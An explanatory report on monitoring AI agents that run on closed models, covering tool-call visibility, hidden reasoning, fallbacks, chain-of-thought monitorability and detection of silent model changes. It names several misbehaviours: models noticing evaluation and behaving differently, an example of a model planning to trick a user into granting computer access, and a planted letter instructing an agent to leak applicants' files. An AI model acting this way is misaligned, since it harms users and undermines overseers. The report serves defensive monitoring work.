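# Runtime monitoring of closed AI models and third-party tools: what can be seen, what goes missing and what it costs

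## What is runtime monitoring, and who can do it?

Runtime monitoring means watching software while it runs to notice faults, and if possible stop them, before the damage spreads. Engineers have monitored servers and websites this way for decades. Companies have now begun monitoring AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as looking up a record or sending a message. A runtime monitor is anything that examines an agent's behaviour during a run or soon after it. It can be a few lines of code that reject payments above a limit, a second language model that reads the agent's output, or a person who reviews a queue of cases.

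The organisation that puts an agent to work, called the deployer, often owns only some of the agent's parts. The language model is frequently a closed model, or black box, which means the deployer can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot see the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or the internal calculations. Those stay with the model provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. Other companies operate many of the tools. The deployer is responsible for what the agent does, but some of the evidence of what the agent did is on machines the deployer cannot inspect.

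### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, the model "never runs anything on its own". To let it act, developers wrap it in a harness, a program that sends it inputs, reads its outputs and carries out its tool calls. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness as a loop that takes a user's input and uses the model to generate either tool calls or replies.

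A tool call is a model's structured request to run a tool, giving the tool's name and arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives the example of a user asking about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a list of available tools. The model returns a call to a weather tool, with Paris as the location. The application's own code fetches the weather and sends the result back, and the model then writes its answer or makes another tool call. Each new request usually repeats the earlier messages, so the provider receives the results of every tool the customer runs as well as what the user typed.

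What a customer can monitor and control depends largely on whose machine runs the tool. When the customer's own code runs it, that code can inspect the arguments first and refuse to continue. A place where a control can do this is called an enforcement point. Claude's web search, by contrast, runs on Anthropic's servers, where the model may search, read the results and search again several times within a single request. The response lists the searches and their results, but the customer's program usually receives that list after the searches have finished, so the customer can review them but can't stop individual ones.

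Many outside tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The application that contains the agent, called the host, opens a separate client for each server, which provides the tool. A server may be a program on the same computer or a remote service run by another company. Under the protocol's design principles, a server gets only the context it needs, and the full conversation stays with the host. The host has to enforce that rule, so a poorly built host can still send a server too much.

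### What the records contain

Telemetry means the records that a running system sends out about itself. Logs are dated entries about single events, metrics are running measurements such as delay or cost, and traces link the steps of one run. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from the project behind a widely used telemetry standard, defines a trace as the path of a single request through several services. A trace consists of spans, and according to OpenTelemetry, each span covers one operation and includes its name, timing and other details.

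Agents need fuller traces than ordinary web services do. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and repair agents, points out that programmers largely fix a conventional service's interfaces in advance. But a model generates much of what passes between an agent's steps, and this text can vary between runs. The trace therefore has to keep the inputs and outputs of every step.

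Two of their examples show how much the records can reveal. In a log from a refund system, one agent approves a refund but writes the reason under the wrong field name. A third of a second later, the refund service rejects the request because the required field is missing. Anyone who reads the entries in order can find the cause. In the other example, a patient asks an agent to move a medical appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no replacement. Every tool call returns a success code, so a monitor that looks only for errors would miss that the agent didn't follow the order the patient asked for.

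### Testing, blocking and reviewing

Developers test a system before release on inputs they choose and in conditions they control, while monitoring measures it in real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring broadly as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial working operation. This includes field studies and incident tracking as well as runtime monitoring of individual runs. The report gives several reasons why testing before release is not enough. A model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions, and users and connected tools create situations that testers did not anticipate. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

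Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. They argue that companies should treat security failures in LLM-enabled applications as normal operating conditions, and that the lack of monitoring is now the main barrier to trustworthy deployment, ahead of any shortfall in the models' abilities. This is a position paper, with no experiment to support that ranking. The narrower claim, that some failures will get past testing and somebody has to catch them, does not depend on that ranking.

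A monitor can run a blocking check before an action or review the action afterwards. A blocking check delays every step it covers, because the action can't go ahead until the check finishes. A review afterwards causes no delay and can lead to a repair, but it can't prevent the action.

Wang and colleagues compared repairing an agent's mistakes after a run with interrupting the run when something goes wrong. They built 32 small tasks, such as processing an order or recovering from an outage, and ran each three times, for 96 samples. In 72 of these they planted a mistake, such as picking the wrong order or skipping a policy check. Every change to an order left a permanent entry, so a later correction could fix the final state without erasing the wrongful change. With no intervention, 25% of the samples ended in the correct state and 50% avoided unsafe operations. Repair after the run raised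 the share ending in the correct state to 99%, but the share avoiding unsafe operations stayed at 50%. When a detector watched the run and interrupted it at the first clear anomaly, 87.5% avoided unsafe operations.

The detector in this experiment found all 72 planted mistakes and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean samples. Deployers should not expect that accuracy on real traffic, so the result is best read as showing how much the timing of checks matters when detection is nearly perfect. Some harm still occurred because the agent completed an irreversible action before the monitor's next check. Only a check immediately before the action could have prevented it.

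### A bank and its three tools

In this invented example, a bank uses an agent to take on new customers. The agent runs on a closed model and has three tools. The first is the bank's own code, which calls the interface of a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. The second is a vendor's identity document check, which runs on the vendor's servers and which the agent reaches over MCP. The third is web search, which the model provider runs. The agent makes 10,000 runs a day, one for each application. Each run has 30 steps, where a step is one request to the model plus the action that follows from it. At five steps a minute, a run lasts six minutes. The agent takes 300,000 steps a day, and if applications arrive evenly around the clock, about 42 runs are under way at any moment.

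Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three-quarters of an English word, and providers usually charge by the token. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, which is 60,000 tokens long by the last step, or about 45,000 words. A day's runs produce 600 million tokens of new text. At 250 words a minute, it would take about 3,750 people, each reading for eight hours, to read it all in a day.

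Zhang and colleagues divide the path of a typical request into eight stages, with possible loops in the middle. Processing an application at the bank follows much the same path. An applicant fills in a form on the bank's website and uploads a photograph of her passport. The harness requests the list of available tools from the vendor's MCP server, then sends the model provider the bank's instructions, the tool descriptions and the form. The model returns a tool call for the credit bureau with the applicant's name, birth date and address. The bank's code checks the call, queries the bureau and adds the result to the next request.

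Some steps later, the model requests a document check. The harness sends the passport image to the vendor, which returns a verdict, perhaps "genuine" with a confidence score, but doesn't explain how its software reached that verdict or whether an employee looked at the image. The model then checks whether the applicant's employer exists. The provider's servers run four searches, and the bank's program receives the list of searches after they finish. The model's final output recommends that the bank open the account. The bank's account system then opens it or sends the case to a member of staff.

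The bank can put a blocking check before the bureau query, the upload to the vendor and the opening of the account, but not before an individual search. For searches, its main choice is whether to enable the tool.

### Who sees what

| Party | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The bank's instructions, the form, every tool result that the bank sends back, the model's outputs and the web searches; it alone has the weights and internal states | What the bank's code did with a tool call, beyond the result it reports; how the vendor reached its verdict; whether the bank opened the account |
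| Bank | Everything its harness sends and receives, including the list of searches; its own systems and the final decision | The weights and internal states; much of the model's reasoning, which providers often hide or shorten; the inner workings of the bureau, the vendor and the search service |
| Credit bureau | The bank's query and its own files | The rest of the conversation; whether an agent or a clerk composed the query; the decision |
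| Document vendor | The passport image, the arguments that came with it and its own processing | The rest of the conversation, including the bureau's answer; the decision |
| Applicant (the bank's customer) | What she submitted and what the bank tells her | The tool calls, the results and the model's part in the decision |

The provider's machines process the whole exchange, but the contract determines how much of it the provider's staff can read. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the logs, with exceptions such as images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. If a bank chooses this option to protect applicants' privacy, its own logs may be the only full record of a run.

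Zero retention also narrows what the provider can monitor. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction alone, although some serious risks show up only across several, such as when an agent carries on after a user has told it to stop. The company previewed a system, Private Safety Processing, that looks for patterns across related interactions. Under this design, the customer receives the full alerts, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of a problem unless the customer shares more.

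Providers mainly monitor for misuse of their models. An agent that misreads a credit file and rejects a creditworthy applicant breaks no usage policy, so a provider's classifier is unlikely to flag it. The bank has to catch that mistake. It knows its own lending rules and has the records from all three tools, but it can't see inside the model. Wang and colleagues note that companies that run an open model on their own machines can record its internal states, including the scores it assigns to candidate tokens, and search them for signs of trouble. Customers of a closed model can monitor only its inputs and outputs.

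### What practitioners told NIST

The report by Rao and colleagues, published by NIST in March 2026 as AI 800-4, gathers complaints from people who do this work. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal employees, one for 26 invited outside experts and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of "over 250", and its acknowledgements mention about 200 outside experts. The organisers took notes rather than recordings, so the quotations are near-verbatim. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme, along with excerpts from 87 papers released by June 2025.

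One attendee said of applications run by outside providers that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". The bank is in the same position with its document vendor. Model developers, in turn, do not know how people use their models unless a deployer tells them. Privacy law and contracts with customers can prevent companies from sharing activity logs even when they would like to.

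Rao and colleagues list the scattering of records across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to logging. According to one of the papers they cite, communication delays also make it impossible to capture the state of all the agents in a large system at once. Four companies hold log entries for the bank's applicant, and unless they agree on a common run number, someone has to match the entries by time and content. The evidence here is thin, consisting of a phrase from the workshop notes and three papers.

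Several attendees said the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring" were an obstacle, particularly for long agent tasks and where a person has to take part. They warned that organisations may skip monitoring because of the expense, but nobody estimated how much it would be.

NIST's announcement of AI 800-4, *New Report*, describes the report's main contribution as documenting challenges and reporting experts' views. AI 800-4 contains no measurements, so a bank cannot use it to estimate how often logs go missing or what share of a budget monitoring takes. The attendees it draws on had an interest in the subject, and many were invited. The report is good evidence that practitioners meet these problems but weak evidence of how large the problems are. The attendees also left open who should do the monitoring and who should fix any faults found. The law settles part of this for some deployers,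 including banks.

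## What does a customer see of a closed model?

At each of the 30 steps in an application, the bank's only direct evidence of the model's work is the provider's response. In the late-2026 interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that response contains the model's full answer and tool calls, a token count, and at most a summary of the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while reasoning before it answers.

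### One request, field by field

When the bank's agent has just received the credit bureau's file and must choose what to do next, the request to the model contains the conversation, the list of tools and the model's name. In OpenAI's documented interface for models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, the request can also set the reasoning effort, which guides how much the model reasons, and a limit on the tokens it generates.

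The text and tool calls in the response are the bank's best evidence, because they arrive complete and the bank's code can check them before acting on them.

Some models also write short notes between tool calls. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to reasoning in its Claude models, describes these notes as progress updates that tell the person watching what the model just found and what it will do next. A monitor can't rely on them as a log. By default the customer doesn't receive them, and the most the customer can get is a summary of each one. The model can also skip notes, and it writes fewer at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, where a reviewer would probably want them most.

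All three providers report how many tokens a model used for reasoning. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* names a field for this in the usage record, and Google has a similar one for Gemini. The count is a crude signal but costs nothing extra to log. If a decision normally takes 400 reasoning tokens and one application takes 20,000, a reviewer might want to look at that application, though they can't tell from the count alone why it took more.

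A monitor could learn more from token probabilities. A model chooses each token from a set of candidates with different probabilities, and some interfaces return these probabilities, usually as "logprobs". A monitor could use them to find, for example, a digit in a passport number that the model was unsure about. Logprobs are often unavailable on newer models, although the evidence for this comes mostly from developers' forum posts. One post, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message from OpenAI's GPT-5 series stating that reasoning models do not support them. In another, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got them from GPT-5.1 by setting the reasoning effort to "none", but lost them again when asking for output in a fixed format. OpenAI rejects the "none" setting on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so if the GPT-5 restriction still applies, customers cannot get logprobs from those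 models.

Google's customers have had similar trouble getting token probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had been using them on two Gemini 3 models until the same request suddenly returned an error. A reply to LossFunctionary in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* says their absence from Google's newer interface is intended. Anthropic's sample responses have no field for token probabilities. A bank's monitor that depends on them could suddenly stop working.

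Some fields don't mean quite what their names suggest. On recent OpenAI models, a customer can change the reasoning effort partway through a conversation, but the response still shows the original setting, so a log that copies this field will record the wrong effort for every step after the change. The model's name is also useful, but it can stay the same when the underlying model changes.

### Summaries and encrypted blocks

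The providers' treatment of reasoning differs mainly in the default settings.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning text | Never | Never, whatever the display setting | Never |
| Readable summary | Only if the customer asks; may require the customer to verify its organisation | Only if the customer asks, on Claude 5 and later models | Only if the customer asks |
| Encrypted reasoning | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the response | Yes, in the signature of each reasoning block | Yes, in "thought signatures" |
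| Count of reasoning tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charge | Full reasoning, at the output rate | Full reasoning, at the output rate | Full reasoning, added to the output |

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, while the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary.

The encrypted blocks let a model pick up its reasoning where it left off. The customer's program sends the block back with the next request, and the provider's servers decrypt it. The bank stores its agent's reasoning on its own disks but can't read it. In *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, McCanna describes checking his own logs, where he expected the reasoning of Anthropic's coding agent and found a 600-character signature with no text. He warned readers to know this before they promise anyone an audit trail. He also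 wrote that the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement, so a large customer may be able to negotiate access that no display setting provides. A bank that archives the blocks might ask the provider to decrypt them for an investigation, but Anthropic's guide describes decryption only as a way to continue a conversation.

A summary is easier to use, but the customer has no original to compare it with. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and says that it preserves the key ideas. Summaries can also be missing. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply giving OpenAI's internal position called missing summaries "known and expected" on the older o3 model, particularly when the request included tools, as an agent's requests nearly always do. The reply said that OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5. *Gemini thinking*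 describes Google's newer interface, in which every reasoning step has an encrypted signature but the summary may be empty. Anthropic sometimes withholds parts of the reasoning for safety and returns an encrypted block in their place. A monitor should therefore check the token count before concluding from an empty summary that the model did no reasoning.

Several recent Claude models may decline requests for their internal reasoning, and Anthropic charges for the declined request. This can happen if the bank has the agent write out its reasoning where the bank can read it, for example in an extra "reasoning" field in every tool call. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists that design among the common causes of a refusal. The bank may still ask for a short explanation of a decision or the evidence behind it. The explanation will be useful for a case file, but the model writes it for a reader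 and can leave out something that influenced the decision.

Encrypted reasoning also limits how a monitor can edit the conversation. Suppose the bank's privacy filter blanks out a passport number in an earlier tool result. On GPT-6.2 and later, OpenAI discards any reasoning that came after the edited text. On Anthropic's newest models, the request can fail. A filter like this should remove the number before the result first goes to the model.

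### Refusals and substitute models

The safety classifiers, like the weights and internal states, stay with the provider. They are separate programs that check for dangerous content and can stop a request. The customer sees only the outcome. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the response is marked as a refusal and usually includes a category, such as cyber or biological harm, and a short explanation, though the category is sometimes blank. Technically, the response counts as a success, not an error.

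Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger these classifiers. At the bank, a check on an applicant's employer might trigger one if she works in a laboratory that handles dangerous microbes. If a classifier wrongly stopped one step in 10,000, a rate invented for this example, the bank would see 30 refusals a day. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline certain requests, but Mythos 5 does not.

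On Anthropic's API, a customer can choose to have a declined request passed automatically to another Claude model. The response's model field names the model that answered, a marker shows where one model took over from another, and the usage record lists each attempt. A bank that logs these details can therefore find every switch that Anthropic reports.

A customer could easily log the wrong model when a refused request falls back to a substitute. Anthropic remembers the fallback for about an hour and may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute. Those responses have no marker because no model refused, so only the model field and the usage record reveal the substitute. If the refusal came at step 5 of a 30-step application, a different and perhaps less capable model could handle the remaining 25 steps. Logs can also be wrong when the response is streamed, meaning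 it arrives piece by piece. The opening message names the first model, so if that model stops partway through, a log that saves only that name will attribute the substitute's work to it. A response that arrives all at once leaves out whatever the first model wrote before the refusal.

Testers also need to know which model produced each reply, and the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, records this. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* says that Inspect ignores the fallback option, and gives a warning, when a customer reaches Claude through certain cloud platforms. In Claude's own apps, by contrast, automatic switching is on by default, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. In every case the customer depends on the provider's account of which model ran.

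### What a monitor loses without the reasoning

Losing the model's reasoning matters most when an action looks normal but the grounds for it are wrong. Suppose the bank's agent rejects an applicant and writes that her income is too low. The bank's log records both the rejection and the stated reason. If the model had also given weight to her nationality, this might appear in the chain of thought but would be missing from the log. A reviewer would check her income, find it close to the limit and accept the rejection. But if the agent had skipped the credit bureau query, the missing tool call would be enough to reveal the mistake.

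Some experimental evidence suggests that the loss is large. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares monitors that read only the model's actions, only its chain of thought, or all its messages. It tests unusual models that run the same layers repeatedly, and the number of repetitions is called the loop depth. Monitors that read only actions did much worse than the other two kinds, and on some tasks their results also fell more sharply as the loop depth increased.

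The paper offers an explanation based on tasks whose prompts included a cue that could influence the answer. It compares responses to identical prompts at loop depths of 4, 6 and 8. In several examples from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small model, the final answer became shorter as the depth increased and stopped mentioning the link to the cue, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation. The reasoning still included the link explicitly. The paper cautions that these are selected illustrations and not evidence that the model was hiding anything. They show how an action monitor can miss evidence simply because the model wrote a shorter answer.

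These results may not carry over to large commercial models, which differ in size and possibly in design. An ideal monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions would never do worse than one that reads only the actions, because it could ignore the reasoning whenever it was useless. But the extra text can mislead a real monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows mathematically that practical chain-of-thought monitors can outperform practical monitors of the output, but not that they always will. The bank can't use either result to calculate how much it loses without the full reasoning. Its monitor would have the actions plus a summary of the reasoning, so it would probably do better than a monitor of actions alone and worse than one with the full reasoning.

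### Does the visible reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

A model's chain of thought does not always give the real reason for its answer, so reading it could give a reviewer false confidence. Some people conclude that customers who can't see it are missing little.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two properties that this objection conflates: faithfulness, which is whether the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning, and monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use the text to catch dangerous actions. The paper argues that monitorability requires the incriminating part of the reasoning to appear in a form the monitor can read whenever a model succeeds at a harmful action that requires reasoning, but the text can otherwise be incomplete. In the paper's example, a model writes that it will trick a user into granting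 it full access to a computer. A monitor that reads this sentence has grounds to stop the run, whether or not the rest of the text accurately describes how the model works.

The requirement fails if the model's written reasoning is coded or illegible, or if the model doesn't write its reasoning down. It also covers only actions that need reasoning, and many of the bank's decisions may not. A model can probably reject an application with a borderline income without working through it in writing, so a chain of thought that never mentions nationality is poor evidence that nationality played no part. The objection is therefore a good argument against using visible reasoning to clear an agent of suspicion, but a weaker one against using it to raise an alarm. The objection applies more strongly to summaries, because the summariser might leave out the relevant sentence.

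### Paying for text that nobody outside can read

Hidden reasoning can make up most of a response. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows a request to an OpenAI model that used 2,624 reasoning tokens to produce an answer of a few hundred tokens. OpenAI says its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the customer pays for the input and the reasoning and may receive no visible answer.

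The customer may also pay for the same reasoning again on later steps. Recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the conversation, and Anthropic charges for it as input each time. Google says that sending its thought signatures back increases the input charge.

If each of the bank's steps used 1,000 reasoning tokens, the bank would pay for 300 million tokens a day that it could not read. A 10% overcount would add 30 million tokens to the daily bill, and the bank would have nothing in its records to check the count against. None of the work described here reports a provider overcharging this way, but the customer can't rule it out, and an accidental counting error would be just as hard to notice.

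*CoIn* (2025) proposes a way to audit the number of hidden tokens without revealing the text. The first of its two parts checks the quantity. It turns each hidden token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning, and uses the embedding as a fingerprint. It then arranges the fingerprints in a hash tree. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice nobody can alter the data without changing the code. In a standard hash tree, a program hashes every fingerprint, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash remains at the top.

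Once the provider has committed to that top code, it can't change the fingerprints beneath it without changing the code. The customer picks a few positions at random and asks for their fingerprints and the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the path to the top. For 2,624 tokens, each path takes about 12 hashes, so the check takes little computation. If the recomputed code matches the original, the fingerprint was in the tree at that position.

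A dishonest provider could still fill the tree with junk. CoIn's second check therefore uses a small neural network to score how closely the sampled reasoning tokens relate in meaning to one another and to the answer. Padding should get low scores, but it would be harder to detect if it stayed on topic. Neither check could tell whether the model had reasoned for longer than the task needed. The provider also has to cooperate, because only it has the hidden tokens.

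*Predictive Auditing* instead proposes estimating how long the hidden reasoning should be. The amount of reasoning varies widely between tasks, so an estimate is more likely to reveal a persistent overcount across thousands of requests than to settle a dispute about one. Either audit could help the bank check its bill, but neither would show a monitor the content of the model's reasoning when it rejected the applicant.

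### Why providers withhold the reasoning

Providers worry about their models being copied through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Detailed reasoning from a strong model is valuable training material. OpenAI removes stored reasoning from a conversation when the customer moves to another organisation or a less capable model, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. Anthropic says that showing summaries instead of raw reasoning prevents misuse.

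OpenAI has also cited safety as the reason customers see only summaries, in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which was written for the older o3 and o4-mini models. When a customer switches the summary off, Anthropic's answer starts sooner because its servers don't have to send the summary first. That speed is a sensible reason to make summaries optional in a chat window, but it does not explain why a bank that is willing to wait can't have the original text.

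The worry about copying explains it at least partly. The bank has no plans to build a rival model, but at 300,000 steps a day it would soon have a large archive of the text a rival would want, and the provider would have to trust the bank to protect it. The risk is much smaller if the bank asks only for the reasoning behind a single disputed application.

Another argument for hiding raw reasoning is that showing it might leave customers worse off. Providers would be under pressure to train their models to produce presentable reasoning. If the models learned to leave embarrassing steps out of the text, the reasoning would become less useful to every monitor, including the provider's own.

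### Is the provider the better monitor?

If only the provider can read the reasoning, it might make sense for the provider to do the monitoring. It could monitor the full chain of thought, and perhaps the model's internal states, and look for the same problem across many customers. OpenAI already sells a similar service. On October 30, it added automatic review to some projects on its platform for agents. When a customer turns it on, a model approves or denies certain tool requests based on the conversation's intent and the risk, and OpenAI bills for the extra tokens.

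How well this works for the bank depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose an applicant uploads a letter with hidden text telling the agent to send other applicants' files to an outside address. Almost any reviewer would recognise that request as dangerous, even without knowing about banking. The provider has an advantage here because it can see the chain of thought, which might show the agent deciding to obey the letter several steps before it tries to send anything.

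Suppose the bank requires a clerk's approval before it queries the credit bureau a second time about the same person within 30 days. The applicant applied last week, and today the agent queries the bureau again. To the provider, this looks like an ordinary credit check on someone who wants an account, because the earlier query took place in a different conversation and the record of it is in the bank's database. The bank can catch the repeated query with a few lines of code and no access to the model's reasoning.

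The bank could write the rule into its instructions, where the provider's reviewer might take it into account. That would help with rules that depend only on the conversation. This rule also depends on last week's query. The bank would have to look that query up and give it to the reviewer, and by then the bank's own code could make the check.

The case of the applicant rejected over her nationality is harder, because the provider and the bank each lack something the other has. The provider may have a chain of thought that includes the real reason, but it has little reason to examine a routine rejection. The bank has a strong incentive to investigate but sees only the statement that her income was too low. Rao and colleagues list a lack of information sharing, including about model components, among the challenges common to every kind of monitoring they studied.

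## How can a customer tell that the model has changed?

The bank's log records the name of the model that answered each request, but the provider decides which model that name refers to. The bank tested its agent before launch, and those results may no longer hold if the provider later changes the model but keeps the name. *Silent Updates* (2026) points to a similar problem in compliance, where the model described in the paperwork may not be the one customers are using.

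### Four causes of changed behaviour

The simplest cause of a change is an announced update. Some model names are aliases that the provider points to a newer version when it releases one. A customer can usually avoid the switch by requesting a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for as long as the provider offers it.

The hardware and software that run a model can change even when its dated name stays the same. Providers replace chips, rewrite the code that picks each token and adjust safety rules. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that they can do this without changing the address where customers send requests.

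A provider can also save money by serving a cheaper version. It might quantize the model, storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some precision. Or it might answer with a smaller model. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a dishonest provider that serves a cheaper version for only a small share of requests.

Finally, something may have broken, in which case the provider may not know that anything has changed.

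From outside, all of these can look the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes the question of whether an endpoint (the address that serves a model) is running model A or model B from the question of whether it is running the same configuration as last week. Methods built to tell two models apart average out the variation within each one, but a customer may need to see that variation to notice a small change.

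### Repeating fixed test prompts

The bank could invent 200 applications with known correct decisions, run them through the model before launch, and run them again every day. This requires only ordinary access, and the bank's staff can understand the result without statistics because it concerns their own task.

Chance limits what such a small test can show. If the model gets 95% of the cases right, its score on 200 cases will often move by up to three percentage points even if the model hasn't changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 95% to 92%, with a 5% false alarm rate, the bank would need just over 1,000 cases in each run.

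*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of this kind. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, with a prompt to reason step by step about whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the average response shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version left out the requested steps. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The study showed how much two versions of one product could differ, but it didn't detect an unannounced change, since OpenAI had labelled the two versions of each model separately.

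*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first draft, objected that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, which many readers had mistaken for a loss of ability. Models acquire their abilities in an expensive first stage of training that developers don't repeat, while cheaper fine-tuning afterwards regularly changes how they respond. The draft had also tested only prime numbers. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The June version therefore looked much worse on the original test, where every correct answer was "prime".

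The published figures come from a later draft that includes composite numbers, and the March version still does far better. The choice of numbers may partly explain this. The critics used composites with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about two-thirds of the composites in their range are even or end in 5, which the March version could identify as composite. James Zou, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

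A deployer may not care which side is right. If the bank's program expects an explanation and receives only "No", the agent is broken even if the model could still explain itself when asked differently. The critique also makes this point.

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that customers start using a new version only after it passes such tests. This works for an announced update when the customer can stay on the old version in the meantime. After a silent change, the old version is no longer available, so the tests can only alert the customer to the change.

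### Comparing two sets of outputs

Many tasks have no answer key. For these, a customer can use the method in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which tests whether two sets of outputs could plausibly have come from the same model. The customer picks about 25 prompts, collects around ten responses to each prompt from a reference model and another ten from the service under test, and measures how much the two sets differ.

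To see how the calculation works on a smaller scale, suppose the bank sent one borderline test application to the model ten times last month and ten times today, asking for a one-word answer. The model answered "approve" eight times and "refer" twice last month, but "approve" three times and "refer" seven times today.

The test counts how often two answers match. Last month's ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 29 match. Today's form 45 pairs, of which 24 match. Pairing each of last month's answers with each of today's gives 100 pairs, of which only 38 match. The score adds the two match rates within a month and subtracts twice the rate across months:

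29/45 + 24/45 − 2 × 38/100 ≈ 0.42

If the model had not changed, answers from different months would match about as often as answers from the same month, and the score would be close to zero.

To see whether 0.42 could be luck, a program splits all 20 answers at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the score, repeating this thousands of times. About 7% of the random splits score at least 0.42, and this share is the p-value. A tester who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would not raise an alarm. With 20 answers on each side in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.4%, and the tester would raise an alarm.

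For longer responses, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. In their simulations, with a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model that they had quantized or watermarked. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantization, from 32 bits to 16. It always detected a swap to a different model, except for some swaps within Meta's Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time. Each audit of a real service cost less than a dollar.

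*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later checked the same test on six endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, three honest and three serving a substitute. The test wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 4.67% of the time and missed a substitute 18.67% of the time. The researchers copied the substitutions from patterns they had already found on the market, so a provider that substituted more subtly would probably escape detection more often.

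Gao and colleagues could run Meta's published weights to produce reference outputs. The bank can't do that with a closed model, so it has to use outputs it saved earlier from the same model. Comparing new outputs with these can show that something has changed since then, but not whether the bank was getting the advertised model to begin with.

A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a service with its baseline, typically every few hours, and combines the evidence from successive tests before it records a change.

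### Tracking token probabilities

A response of a few words contains much less information than the probabilities used to generate it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the servers process each request alongside other customers'. The test therefore sends the letter ten times, averages each candidate's log probability and compares the averages with those from an earlier set of ten. It uses the same shuffling procedure to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

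The comparison of methods used 290 altered versions of five small open models, some changed by a single step of fine-tuning. The table reports AUC, the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Access needed | Requests on each side of a comparison | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fixed algebra questions | Text only | 1,000 | 0.878 | $332 |
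| Model Equality Testing | Text only | 250 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | 10 | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and assume one response to each prompt every hour. The margins of error for the accuracy of token probabilities and fixed questions overlap, so the clearest advantage of token probabilities is their lower price. Model Equality Testing scores poorly here partly because many of the changes are much smaller than the ones Gao and colleagues tested.

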